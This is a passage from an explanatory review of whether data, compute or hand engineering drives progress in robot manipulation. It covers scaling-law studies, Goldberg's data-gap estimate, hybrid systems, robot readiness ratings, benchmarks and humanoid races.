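| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times |

For a fixed success rate, the number of demonstrations $N$ needed at clearance $P$ followed

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

where $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants. The constant $c$ is the limit of the system's precision. As $P$ gets close to $c$, the data requirement grows without bound. For the peg task, $c$ was 2.35 mm. Tightening the clearance from 5 to 4 mm raised $\log N$ by almost as much as tightening it from 10 to 5.

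Engineering could change this limit. $c$ rose to 3.85 mm when Xu and colleagues removed the camera on the robot's wrist, and fell to 1.27 mm when they changed the demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a hand-written program that was given the exact positions of the peg and the hole. Its first version paused to correct its alignment and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A later version inserted the peg without pausing and succeeded only half the time, but the team kept only its successful attempts, which were much easier for a policy to copy.

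All the experiments were run in simulation, with one training run for each combination of clearance and dataset size. The limit is an extrapolation, because the tightest clearance tested was 4 mm. Still, the results suggest that a data-first approach is weakest where hand-engineered control is traditionally strong. They also show that the two approaches can work together, since a person who chooses a better camera or demonstration can greatly reduce the amount of data that has to be collected.

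### Prediction error and success on real robots

Many scaling laws describe how accurately a network predicts actions or camera images, which is easier to measure than the robot's success rate. But more accurate predictions don't always lead to a higher success rate. Xu and colleagues found that the difference between a policy's actions and the demonstrator's didn't reliably predict success, so they counted completed tasks instead. *Physical AI* cites an earlier study, robomimic, in which the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error did significantly worse than the version with the most successes.

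One reason is that predictions are scored on situations from the demonstrations, while a robot's own actions affect the situations it faces. A small error puts the gripper slightly off course, so the next camera image looks less like the training data and the next action is worse. Averaging the prediction error over every moment can also hide a mistake that lasts a fraction of a second, such as opening the gripper too early.

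In Xiaomi's tests, adding data reduced prediction error more than enlarging the model from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion parameters did, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* names data as the main bottleneck. On the real robot, the same enlargement raised the success rate from 61% to 79%. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours raised success by 6 percentage points, and doubling the model from 5.1 billion to 10.5 billion parameters raised it by 4. These robot results do little to show that data matters much more than model size.

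Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied the connection more closely in *RoboJEPA*. RoboJEPA is a world model that predicts how the robot's actions will change a numerical summary of the camera image. The robot receives a photograph of the desired result. A planner then tries many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph.

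For simple reaching tasks in simulation, more training compute gave lower prediction error and better performance. When the arm had to go around an obstacle, performance depended only weakly on compute, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. The models had been trained to predict only two steps ahead using their own predictions, and going around the obstacle required predicting further ahead. When the researchers repeated the last phase of training with ten-step predictions and sharper images, performance rose steadily with compute.

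On a real robot arm, success rates generally improved with model size. As the model grew from 4 billion parameters to 8 billion, the largest size, they rose from 60% to 67% for grasping, from 30% to 50% for lifting, and from 21% to 27% for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. π0.5 succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts but never lifted an object when told only to lift it. The comparison isn't quite fair to either model, because π0.5 received written instructions instead of photographs and had extra training on data from this type of robot.

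### Is compute the driver?

The best robot manipulation models use little computing power, though they should use a lot if it is what makes robots better at manipulation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the training compute of 26 manipulation models that their developers had tested on real robots. In August 2025, the training compute trend for the largest of these was about 1% of the trend for frontier AI models in other fields.

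Compute for robot models has still grown quickly. The trend line goes from $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP at the start of 2018 to $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ in August 2025. Over 7.6 years, that is a growth factor of

$$\left(\frac{2.3 \times 10^{24}}{2.7 \times 10^{19}}\right)^{1/7.6} \approx 4.5$$

per year. The individual models suggest that much of this growth came early. Google DeepMind's RT-2 used $5.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in July 2023, and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 used $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ almost two years later. One model from 2025 reached $1.4 \times 10^{24}$, but PaLM-SayCan, which had a complete language model as one of its parts, had already reached $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ in 2022.

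Epoch AI counts all the compute that went into any pretrained network that influences the robot's actions. Much of the growth in compute therefore reflects roboticists starting to reuse large language and vision models. Among the models for which Epoch AI separated robotics-specific compute from pretraining compute, the most robotics-specific compute any model used was only about $10^{23}$ FLOP. The counts exclude the compute used for simulation and for generating training data, which can be considerable.

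Two more recent models each used no more compute for robot-specific training than NVIDIA had used by mid-2025. RoboJEPA's largest training run, in October 2026, used $9.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Lumo-1 has about 7 billion parameters and trained on 407 billion tokens (small pieces of text, image or movement), so at six FLOP per parameter per token it used about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Neither figure includes the compute used to pretrain the network that the model started from. Companies with more data may have run larger training jobs without publishing the details.

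Many of the laboratories behind these robots also train far larger models, so Epoch AI argues that the gap comes from difficulty in using compute effectively. It suggests that scarce data and hardware constraints cause this difficulty, and that progress could speed up if they eased, because so much unused compute is available. This is plausible, but it relies partly on conversations with experts, and the fact that laboratories use little compute for robots doesn't prove that using more wouldn't help.

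Experiments that hold the data fixed are more informative. When Xiaomi trained a model on 2,500 or 5,000 hours of data, its prediction error on new examples fell and then rose. The model had begun to memorise its training data, so more compute made it worse. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error kept falling throughout training, so more compute kept helping.

RoboJEPA is the strongest case for compute among these studies. Zholus and colleagues kept the data at 23 public datasets, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions, and varied compute by a factor of nearly 5,000. The lowest error for each compute budget $C$ followed

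$$L(C) = F + A\,C^{\,b - \gamma \ln C}$$

which is a power law whose exponent changes as compute grows. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within about 0.001, where the errors themselves were around 0.2. Some abilities also appeared only with more compute. In simulation, reaching emerged at about $10^{20}$ FLOP, while no model could push an object towards a target until about $10^{22}$.

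The same curve suggests that the gains from more compute are nearly over, because its fitted floor makes up more than 90% of the largest model's remaining error. Zholus and colleagues describe the model as close to saturation with its current data and training method. The estimate of the floor is fairly uncertain, though. For simulated scenes, fitting an ordinary power law gives a floor of 0.075 instead of 0.171, although the power law predicted the larger models' errors less well. The longer predictions also lowered the floor without any new robot data, so better methods can make more compute useful again.

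More compute improves manipulation, but only up to a point that depends on the data and the training method. The amount of compute a robot can use while it works is also limited. Even with several GPUs, RoboJEPA's largest model needs several seconds to plan a multi-step movement, which is too slow to catch a slipping glass.

### Why the language-model recipe fits robots poorly

Language-model developers plan training with a rule from a 2022 analysis, which found that a model's parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so a hundred times more compute calls for ten times more parameters and ten times more data. Developers have mostly been able to download the extra text. *Physical AI* estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the data that vision-language models train on. For Xiaomi, however,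 ten times more data would require people to work with handheld grippers for a million hours.

The rule also assumes that each new piece of data is about as informative as the last. Consecutive camera images from a robot are almost identical, and the fiftieth demonstration of opening the same drawer adds little to the first forty-nine. Much of a robot dataset therefore behaves like repeated data. *Physical AI* notes that even in language modelling, returns fall rapidly once a model has gone through the same text about four times. Counting hours or tokens treats this repetition as new information, so a robotics team that follows the language rule may train a larger model than its data can support.

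The FLOP count also leaves out the time people spend collecting data. DROID, a widely used dataset of human-controlled robot arms, contains 76,000 demonstrations that took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect. Suppose 20 operators each record 30 usable hours a week. They can collect 1,000 hours in under two weeks, but the 32,000 hours needed to halve the reducible error at an exponent of 0.2 would take them about a year. Doubling the number of GPUs wouldn't speed up the recording, but compute can take over some of the work that follows. Xiaomi, for example, replaced human annotators with a labelling model.

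Data is more plentiful for driving than for manipulation, because a car can record useful data whenever someone drives it, while people rarely fold laundry or pack boxes with instruments that record every movement of their hands. *Physical AI* describes a study by Baniodeh and colleagues that used 500,000 hours of driving to train models that predict traffic and plan a car's route. With more compute, the models' error fell according to a power law, and they also did better in tests where their own decisions affected what happened next.

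## The shortage of robot data and the case for engineering by hand

Unlike cars, robot arms rarely collect data in everyday use, because few of them do varied work that customers will pay for. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots have far too little training data. He thinks the quickest way to get more is to engineer robots by hand until they are useful enough to collect it at work.

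### The 100,000-year estimate

By Goldberg's estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that go into a large vision-language model. He cites a social media post for the figure and doesn't give the conversion, but it is easy to rebuild. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) gives 15 trillion tokens as a typical order of magnitude for training a large language model. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words per minute. For someone who reads day and night, this gives

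$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{13}}{1.3 \times 300 \times 60 \times 8766} \approx 73{,}000 \text{ years}$$

where 8,766 is the number of hours in a year. At 200 words per minute, the answer is 110,000 years. Goldberg's figure is therefore about right for text alone, which is also how he described it in an interview for The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

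He put the largest robot dataset at about one year of recording. That is close to the 10,000 hours that the company Physical Intelligence collected for its first model, π0, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. Companies have since collected much more data, though not all of it with robots. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, estimates that robotics companies now pretrain on several million hours of first-person video from people wearing cameras.

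| Data | Hours | Years of nonstop recording |
|---|---|---|
| π0, robot data | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Xiaomi, handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist AI, manipulation data | 270,000 | 31 |
| First-person video in 2026, rough range | 1–9 million | 110–1,000 |
| Goldberg's estimate for text and images | 880 million | 100,000 |

The gap is about 3,000-fold for Generalist AI's dataset, and between 100- and 900-fold for first-person video.

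### What the comparison leaves out

These ratios assume that an hour of reading and an hour of folding towels contain equal amounts of information, and there is no good reason to think they do. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* instead assumes that a robot records ten camera images a second and that each image is worth only one useful token, because consecutive images are so similar. One robot would then need about 6,300 years to match the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2. Allowing for time when the robot records nothing useful raises this to about 70,000 years. If each image were worth 100 tokens, the 70,000 years would fall to 700, and nobody knows which value is closer to the truth.

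Robots also don't have to learn everything from robot data. A model built on a vision-language model starts with whatever can be learned about shoes, racks and instructions from the 100,000 years of text and images. Jang reports that general models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are starting to do robot tasks quite competently without special training. But the text can't supply the link between what a robot senses and how it should move.

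The 100,000-year figure is based on how much data developers happened to use for language, not on a measurement of how much robots need. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads only about 200 million tokens before adulthood, 75,000 times fewer than 15 trillion. Better learning methods might therefore need much less data, but Goldberg expects robots to need more, because he thinks physical skills are more complex than language.

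The weakest step is his projection that, at current collection rates, a general-purpose robot will arrive in 100,000 years. Rates have already risen. If the largest dataset, Generalist AI's 31 years of data, doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 years of data in under twelve years. But twelve doublings would be expensive. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* points out that developers can gather existing text for almost nothing, while every hour of robot data wears down the robot and requires electricity and human supervision.

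### Substitutes for robot data

The most direct way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot by remote control, but it is slow and, as Goldberg told The Robot Report, very tedious. Handheld grippers are cheaper because they don't need a robot, but they can't record the robot's joint angles. According to the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, simulation can record joint angles and match the sensors of whichever robot will do the job. However, it is weak at modelling contact, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

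Internet video is the largest source. By Goldberg's figure, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, enough to close a third of the gap if robots could learn from all of it. But a flat image doesn't show the exact three-dimensional path of each finger, and Goldberg doesn't expect computer vision to recover that path accurately in the foreseeable future.

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* argues that combining several sources of data makes the gap manageable. It starts with 70,000 robot-years and divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, to get 0.7 years at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. Dividing by ten twice assumes that the benefits of simulation and video multiply. If each robot-year instead came with ten years of simulation and ten years of video, it would provide 21 years of data, and the project would take 3.3 years. That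 is still short, but it assumes that a simulated year is worth as much as a real one.

In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence argues that substitute data should supplement real robot data, not replace it, because substitutes become a limit as models improve. Suppose a robot is trained on videos of people opening jars. It can use only the movements that its own gripper can also make, and only if the network treats hand and gripper as versions of the same thing. A more powerful network is better at telling them apart, so it can learn one behaviour for hands and another for grippers, and the robot learns less from the video. Engineers can hide the difference, for instance by drawing a robot arm over the human one, but this removes information the network could have used. Levine's company has invested heavily in collecting real robot data, so it benefits if he is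 right.

A paper that Levine co-wrote contains some of the best evidence against part of this argument. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on robot data mixed with three to five hours of first-person video of people doing each task. Software worked out the positions of the hands, and the training treated the person as one more kind of robot. Only the video showed the new part of each task, such as an unfamiliar kitchen. Adding the video raised the success rate for tidying a spice rack from 32% to 71%, and the accuracy of sorting eggs by colour from 57% to 78%.

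Models with little or no robot pretraining gained nothing from the same videos. As pretraining covered more places, tasks and robots, the gains grew, and the models' internal representations of human and robot data moved closer together. From Levine's argument, one would expect them to move apart.

The results still fit his conclusion that video is a supplement. The pretraining used a great deal of robot data, and the model learned from robots alone when to open and close its gripper. When Kareer and colleagues compared human video with data from the robot itself, the two were almost equally useful for two tasks, but for clearing a table the score was 25% with human video and 65% with the robot's data. The people in the videos also wore cameras on their heads and wrists, so the study doesn't show that robots can learn from YouTube.

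Jang goes further. He used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks that broad data can come from almost any source, and that a small amount from the target robot is enough to teach control. One reader made a similar point in reply to Levine, noting that tennis players do most of their training in drills and still learn to play real matches. It is still unclear how much real data a robot needs, and the amount probably varies a lot from task to task.

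### Data about touch

More video might still lack the most important information. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which almost nobody records. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops a match, fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip.

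Brooks also answers people who expect learning to work for hands because it worked for speech, images and text. He argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what people need. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, with methods that go back to telephone networks. There is no comparable tradition of recording touch, sending it elsewhere and playing it back. Brooks therefore expects Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on video of people at work, to fail at dexterity. He has an interest too, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

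The match experiment supports a weaker claim than Brooks needs. The woman was slower and less reliable with numb fingertips, but she still lit the match, so touch wasn't strictly necessary. But she could still feel forces in her muscles and had learned the skill with working fingertips, and a robot that trains only on video has neither advantage.

Many useful tasks also seem to need little touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says robots can fold towels with simple grippers, no touch sensing and a precision of one to three centimetres. Some researchers do record touch. At MIT, volunteers prepare meals while sensors measure the pressure at their fingertips. Another MIT group attaches a robot hand to the glove of a person, who controls its fingers while sensors on the robot's fingers record contact. Brooks calls this a step forward but a long way from human touch.

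His argument therefore implies that companies are collecting the wrong data, not that robots shouldn't learn from data. That would make the gap wider than the table suggests, at least for tasks like lighting a match. More computing power couldn't close that gap, because a network can't recover pressures that nobody measured and that the images don't reveal.

### Putting robots to work

Goldberg proposes having robots collect data while they do paid work. General-purpose robots don't exist yet, so he suggests starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly stay the same. Companies would make the robots reliable with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which includes motion planning, model-predictive control and methods for filtering errors out of sensor readings. The data the robots record would then improve the learned parts of their systems and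 help them with related jobs. Customers would pay for the work, so each extra hour of data would cost the company little.

His main example is Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages. He co-founded the company, so he has a financial interest in this approach. The figures here come from him and Ambi. Over four years, the robots sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. Ambi later used the data to help robots stack packages, a quite different skill. The robots still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help.

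This is far more data than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but it closes very little of his 100,000-year gap. Ambi collected an average of 5.5 years of data per calendar year, and at that rate it would need about 18,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data. To collect that much in ten years, 10,000 robots would have to record around the clock. They would also have to do many different jobs, since sorting 100 million parcels may teach a robot almost nothing about buttoning a shirt.

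The proposal makes most sense as a way to start. Once a robot earns money, a company can afford more robots, and the data can grow with sales. But each new kind of job may need another round of hand engineering before the robots are good enough to sell. The proposal's success therefore depends heavily on how much the data from one job reduces the engineering for the next, and the step from sorting to stacking is only one example.

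Goldberg says Waymo's driverless taxis use the same strategy, though he knows only secondhand that they combine learning with hand engineering. Levine also wants robots to learn on the job. In the abstract for *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, he says most robot learning still uses human demonstrations, and he proposes that robot foundation models improve from their own experience. He and Goldberg agree that the best data will come from robots at work, but they differ over how to make the first robots good enough to collect it.

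### The debate at ICRA

In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Atlanta on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a version of the debate that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes each speaker's position.

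Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for relying on data. Rus said that physical models work in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that equations can't capture tasks such as folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the training data covered more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, an ability that programmers once had to code by hand. Rus and Tedrake also argued that engineers built working sailing ships and combustion engines long before anyone fully understood the science.

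Leslie Kaelbling (also of MIT), Aude Billard (EPFL in Lausanne) and Frank Park (Seoul National University) argued for models. Kaelbling warned that a system without a model may work until it suddenly fails, which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Billard said that robotics differs from language because real data is scarce, simulators are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Park argued that physics and biology supply principles of motion and force that data alone can't fully capture, and that models can help researchers decide which data to collect.

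Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining data with engineering. In his examples, robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could predict.

The best reply to Kaelbling is that a model gives protection only while its assumptions hold. In Song and colleagues' drone races, the hand-engineered controllers were the ones that failed when the physics changed. One reply to Rus is that data may not make a robot reliable even if equations can't handle laundry, since failure rates have fallen slowly as datasets have grown.

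The two sides were closer than the debate's title suggests. Tedrake said that robotics will probably need both data and models, and that it is unsettled which should lead and when. Goldberg's case for hand engineering is about the next few years. He accepts Sutton's view that learning will win in the end, but doubts that investors will wait long enough.

### How hybrid systems work

A hybrid system divides a task between learned and hand-written parts. In a typical design for sorting packages, a neural network uses the camera image to choose where to grip. A geometric calculation called inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that put the gripper there. A motion planner then finds a path that avoids the shelves, and a controller keeps the arm on that path. Engineers can test each part separately and replace it when a better one becomes available. *Is Data all you need?* (Goldberg, 2024)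 describes MANIP, a framework of this kind for untangling cables, surgical stitching and filling bags.

*Imitating What Works* (2026) combines human video with simulation and needs no robot data. The system takes the motion of an object from a video of a person doing the task. A simulator then tries possible grips with that motion and labels those that allow the robot to complete it. A robot might hold a hammer firmly by the head, for instance, but it couldn't drive in a nail that way. Training on these labels teaches the robot to choose grips that suit the task. In tests on a real robot, this was much more reliable than using a standard grip-finding program alone.

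Dividing a task this way also has drawbacks. If five parts each work 98% of the time and fail independently, the whole system works only about 90% of the time. Each part passes on only what its designers thought the next would need. If the network sends the planner a grip position but no warning that the box is sagging, the planner can't slow the robot in response. A single network trained on the whole task could learn to use that information, but engineers would find its failures harder to explain.

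Hybrid systems make it harder to tell whether learning or engineering caused an improvement. But they also allow a fairer test than comparing two different robots, because engineers can replace one hand-written part with a learned one, keep everything else the same, and measure the difference.

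## How well robots perform, and how fast that is changing

Goldberg's plan depends on robots that are already good enough to sell, and in early 2026 autonomous robots met that standard for only a few jobs. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat scripted movements or follow a remote operator. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape, then judged its reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and ability to handle new objects and places.

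| Readiness | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Single skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
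| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and have proven their economic value | Picking warehouse items, working underwater |

Robots do all three navigation tasks outside the lab, but only one of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects. Rivière and Denain attribute this difference to navigation needing less precision. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Road vehicles fit the same pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, autonomous vehicles have reached mass deployment, while other robots still struggle in unstructured environments.

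The ratings are judgements, and much of the evidence comes from company videos. The ratings also depend on how strictly Rivière and Denain defined each task. Cooking ranks below watering plants partly because the cooking task also requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no one has tried with a robot.

### Warehouse picking, cables and furniture

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles items such as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't deal with something. Stretch, a robot from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse robots at over 99%, possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists rather than published tests. The robots do well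 partly because the warehouse's owner can arrange it around them. Vulcan works in an area without people and can barely move from its spot, and an employee has to bring Stretch to each container.

In Rivière and Denain's cable test, a robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop PC case, and the computer must then boot. By February 2026 no robot had tried it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 had plugged cables into a computer's front panel, and another system had inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. If that is accurate, sagging cables are no longer the main obstacle, at least where the robot can see and reach the socket, which it often can't inside a PC case.

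Robots are further from being able to assemble furniture. The test is to assemble something like an IKEA dressing table, of a model the robot hasn't trained on, in at most four times as long as a person takes. In the closest attempt, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, holds planks in position while a person does all the screwing. It handles only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles so that the robot could grip it.

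### What 99% reliability is worth

A success rate of 99% is good for a warehouse and poor for a dressing table. If a job has $n$ steps, each of which succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, the chance of completing it without an error is

$$P = p^n, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If every step must succeed, a robot with a 99% success rate per step finishes a 100-step assembly only 37% of the time. It needs 99.9% per step to finish 90% of the time, and 99.99% to finish 99% of the time. A warehouse robot that succeeds on 99% of its picks needs help about once in 100 picks, and the other 99 items still reach their destination.

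Recovery from mistakes changes this calculation a lot. Suppose the robot detects every failed step and can try once more, again with a 99% chance of success. A step then fails only once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, and the robot finishes the 100-step job 99% of the time. But a robot can't retry after it has smashed the glass, and Rivière and Denain note that mistakes in cooking often can't be undone because timing matters. Errors also tend to cluster. If a step failed because the camera lens is dirty, the second attempt will probably fail too.

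Long uninterrupted runs are more informative than short demonstrations. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. The company also says its robot folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, 99% of them to an acceptable quality. These are among the best results for robots handling soft objects, but towels vary little. For clothing, Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

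Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people to do a task. Rivière and Denain argue that this isn't the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That holds at the fast end of the range, where a robot that takes three times as long does nearly seven hours of human work a day. One that takes ten times as long does only two. Speed matters less in a home, since nobody has to watch the robot do the laundry.

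They consider transfer the main bottleneck, and few demonstrations test it. Physical Intelligence, for instance, showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks. The best exceptions are demonstrations of laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it.

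The assessment provides little evidence on whether learning beats hand-engineered control, because the two mostly do different jobs. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks uses a robot foundation model. The commercial successes are in simpler tasks, where purpose-built systems already worked well. Learned policies have lower success rates partly because companies use them for harder tasks.

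### Tests and deployments later in 2026

The largest independent test since then, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. From 17 September to 28 October 2026, paid operators ran trials in offices, homes, food courts and factories with four kinds of robot: a cheap arm, a research arm, a two-armed system and the Unitree G1 humanoid. They ran two AI systems on the same task in the same conditions, without knowing which was which, and compared how they did. Over 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, three general-purpose AI models did about as well as five robot foundation models. None of the eight could complete open-ended tasks reliably.

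Nguyen and colleagues also gave each robot foundation model the same 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and let it train until it stopped improving. They had recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so the models didn't need to transfer to a new place. Even so, no model completed any of the five tasks on the humanoid, and on average the models got between 13% and 23% of the way through. The rankings also differed greatly between robots. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 was best on the cheap arm, while π0.5 was best on the research arm and the two-armed system. Agreement between the rankings was 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A company's leading results on one robot may therefore be very weak evidence of how well its model would perform on others.

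Most news about humanoids comes from the companies that make them. On 21 October 2026, Tesla told shareholders in a letter that it had started making its Optimus humanoid on a high-volume line in Fremont, California. In the letter, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Tesla called the robots "the first production-quality bots that we have manufactured" and the process "suitable for a commercial product". These statements describe manufacturing, not what the robots can do. According to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), Tesla didn't disclose how many robots it had made or their price.

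Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was more cautious on the same day. He said engineers were still working on Optimus's AI, reliability and service life, and that he expected them to finish by the end of 2027, when Tesla plans to start deliveries to other companies. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that the robot struggles to do varied tasks on its own. The first robots will go to Tesla's Optimus Academy, where 10,000 to 20,000 of them are supposed to practise and collect training data.

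Figure, another humanoid maker, says that it has built more than a thousand of its latest model and that one of them walked on a treadmill for nine days without stopping. This is good evidence of mechanical durability, but Moravec's buyers wanted a robot that could do useful work for six months.

### How fast robots are improving

Measuring a rate of improvement requires repeating the same test, and the clearest repeated tests for humanoids are races. AP's *A Humanoid Robot Sprints to Victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that the winning time in a half-marathon for robots fell from 2 hours 40 minutes in April 2025 to 50 minutes 26 seconds a year later. The second winner was 3.2 times as fast as the first and beat the human world record.

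The improvement in the 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games is less clear because sources give different times for 2025. The winner took 21.50 seconds in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026), and 8.64 seconds in 2026, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). But the Global Times article gives the best time of 2025 as "over 12 seconds". The robots became either 2.5 or about 1.4 times as fast, depending on which 2025 figure is right.

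The half-marathon also wasn't quite the same test in both years. In 2025, operators guided the robots throughout, as China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) describes, while about 40% of the robots in 2026 navigated on their own. The 2026 course was also harder, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). Both changes suggest that the times understate the progress. However, teams could pick up robots that had fallen, and the winner needed help after a collision near the finish.

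Computing power is only one possible cause of the improvement. The winning robot came from the phone maker Honor, whose engineers worked on it for a year. They gave it legs 90 to 95 cm long and a liquid-cooling system adapted from the company's phones, according to Nation Thailand's *China’s humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* (2026). Before the 100 metres, Honor lengthened the legs by another 10 cm. Human-directed engineering clearly contributed, but the race results don't show how much of the improvement came from it and how much came from better control policies. Two races a year apart are also too few to establish a trend.

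Progress in manipulation has been less dramatic. The closest thing to a long-running benchmark on physical robots is *RoboChallenge* (2025), which began in October 2025 and has grown to more than 30 tabletop tasks. On 11 of them, *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports a success rate of 33.6% for its model, compared with 12.7% for π0.5. The new model succeeded more than two and a half times as often, but it reduced failures by only about a quarter, from 87% to 66%. These figures compare two models and don't measure a yearly rate of improvement. *DM0* (2026) found that every model had a low success rate when a single policy had to do all of a robot's tasks, so it also reported partial progress.

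Simulated benchmarks have the opposite problem. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, π0.5 already succeeds in 93% to 99% of attempts, which leaves little room to show improvement. A high score on LIBERO also doesn't mean that the robot has mastered the tasks. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) repeats them with changes to the robot's hardware set-up, and a single change cut π0.5's success rate on one group of tasks from 93% to 56%.

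In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki made the unusually checkable forecast that robots would achieve general-purpose manipulation at human speed and 90% reliability by the end of 2026. Nguyen and colleagues' autumn results make this look very unlikely, although Rintamaki is right that the available tests are primitive.

### Cheaper robots, better parts

Hardware is also improving, mostly through human-directed engineering. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every ten months. Industrial arms are a mature product. Factories made 570,000 of them, and at the current rate output will take about eight years to double.

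Humanoid output was growing fourfold a year, nearly as fast as training compute for manipulation models. But production figures don't measure how good the robots are. Denain and Rivière point out that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work, and regard the growth rate as an anomaly of a tiny market.

Chinese manufacturers now sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges for its own, starting at about $1,600. These are different products, so the gap doesn't show that the price of any one robot fell by 90%. But a laboratory that used to buy one robot can now buy several, which makes physical practice and data collection cheaper. Better hardware engineering can therefore make robots learn faster.

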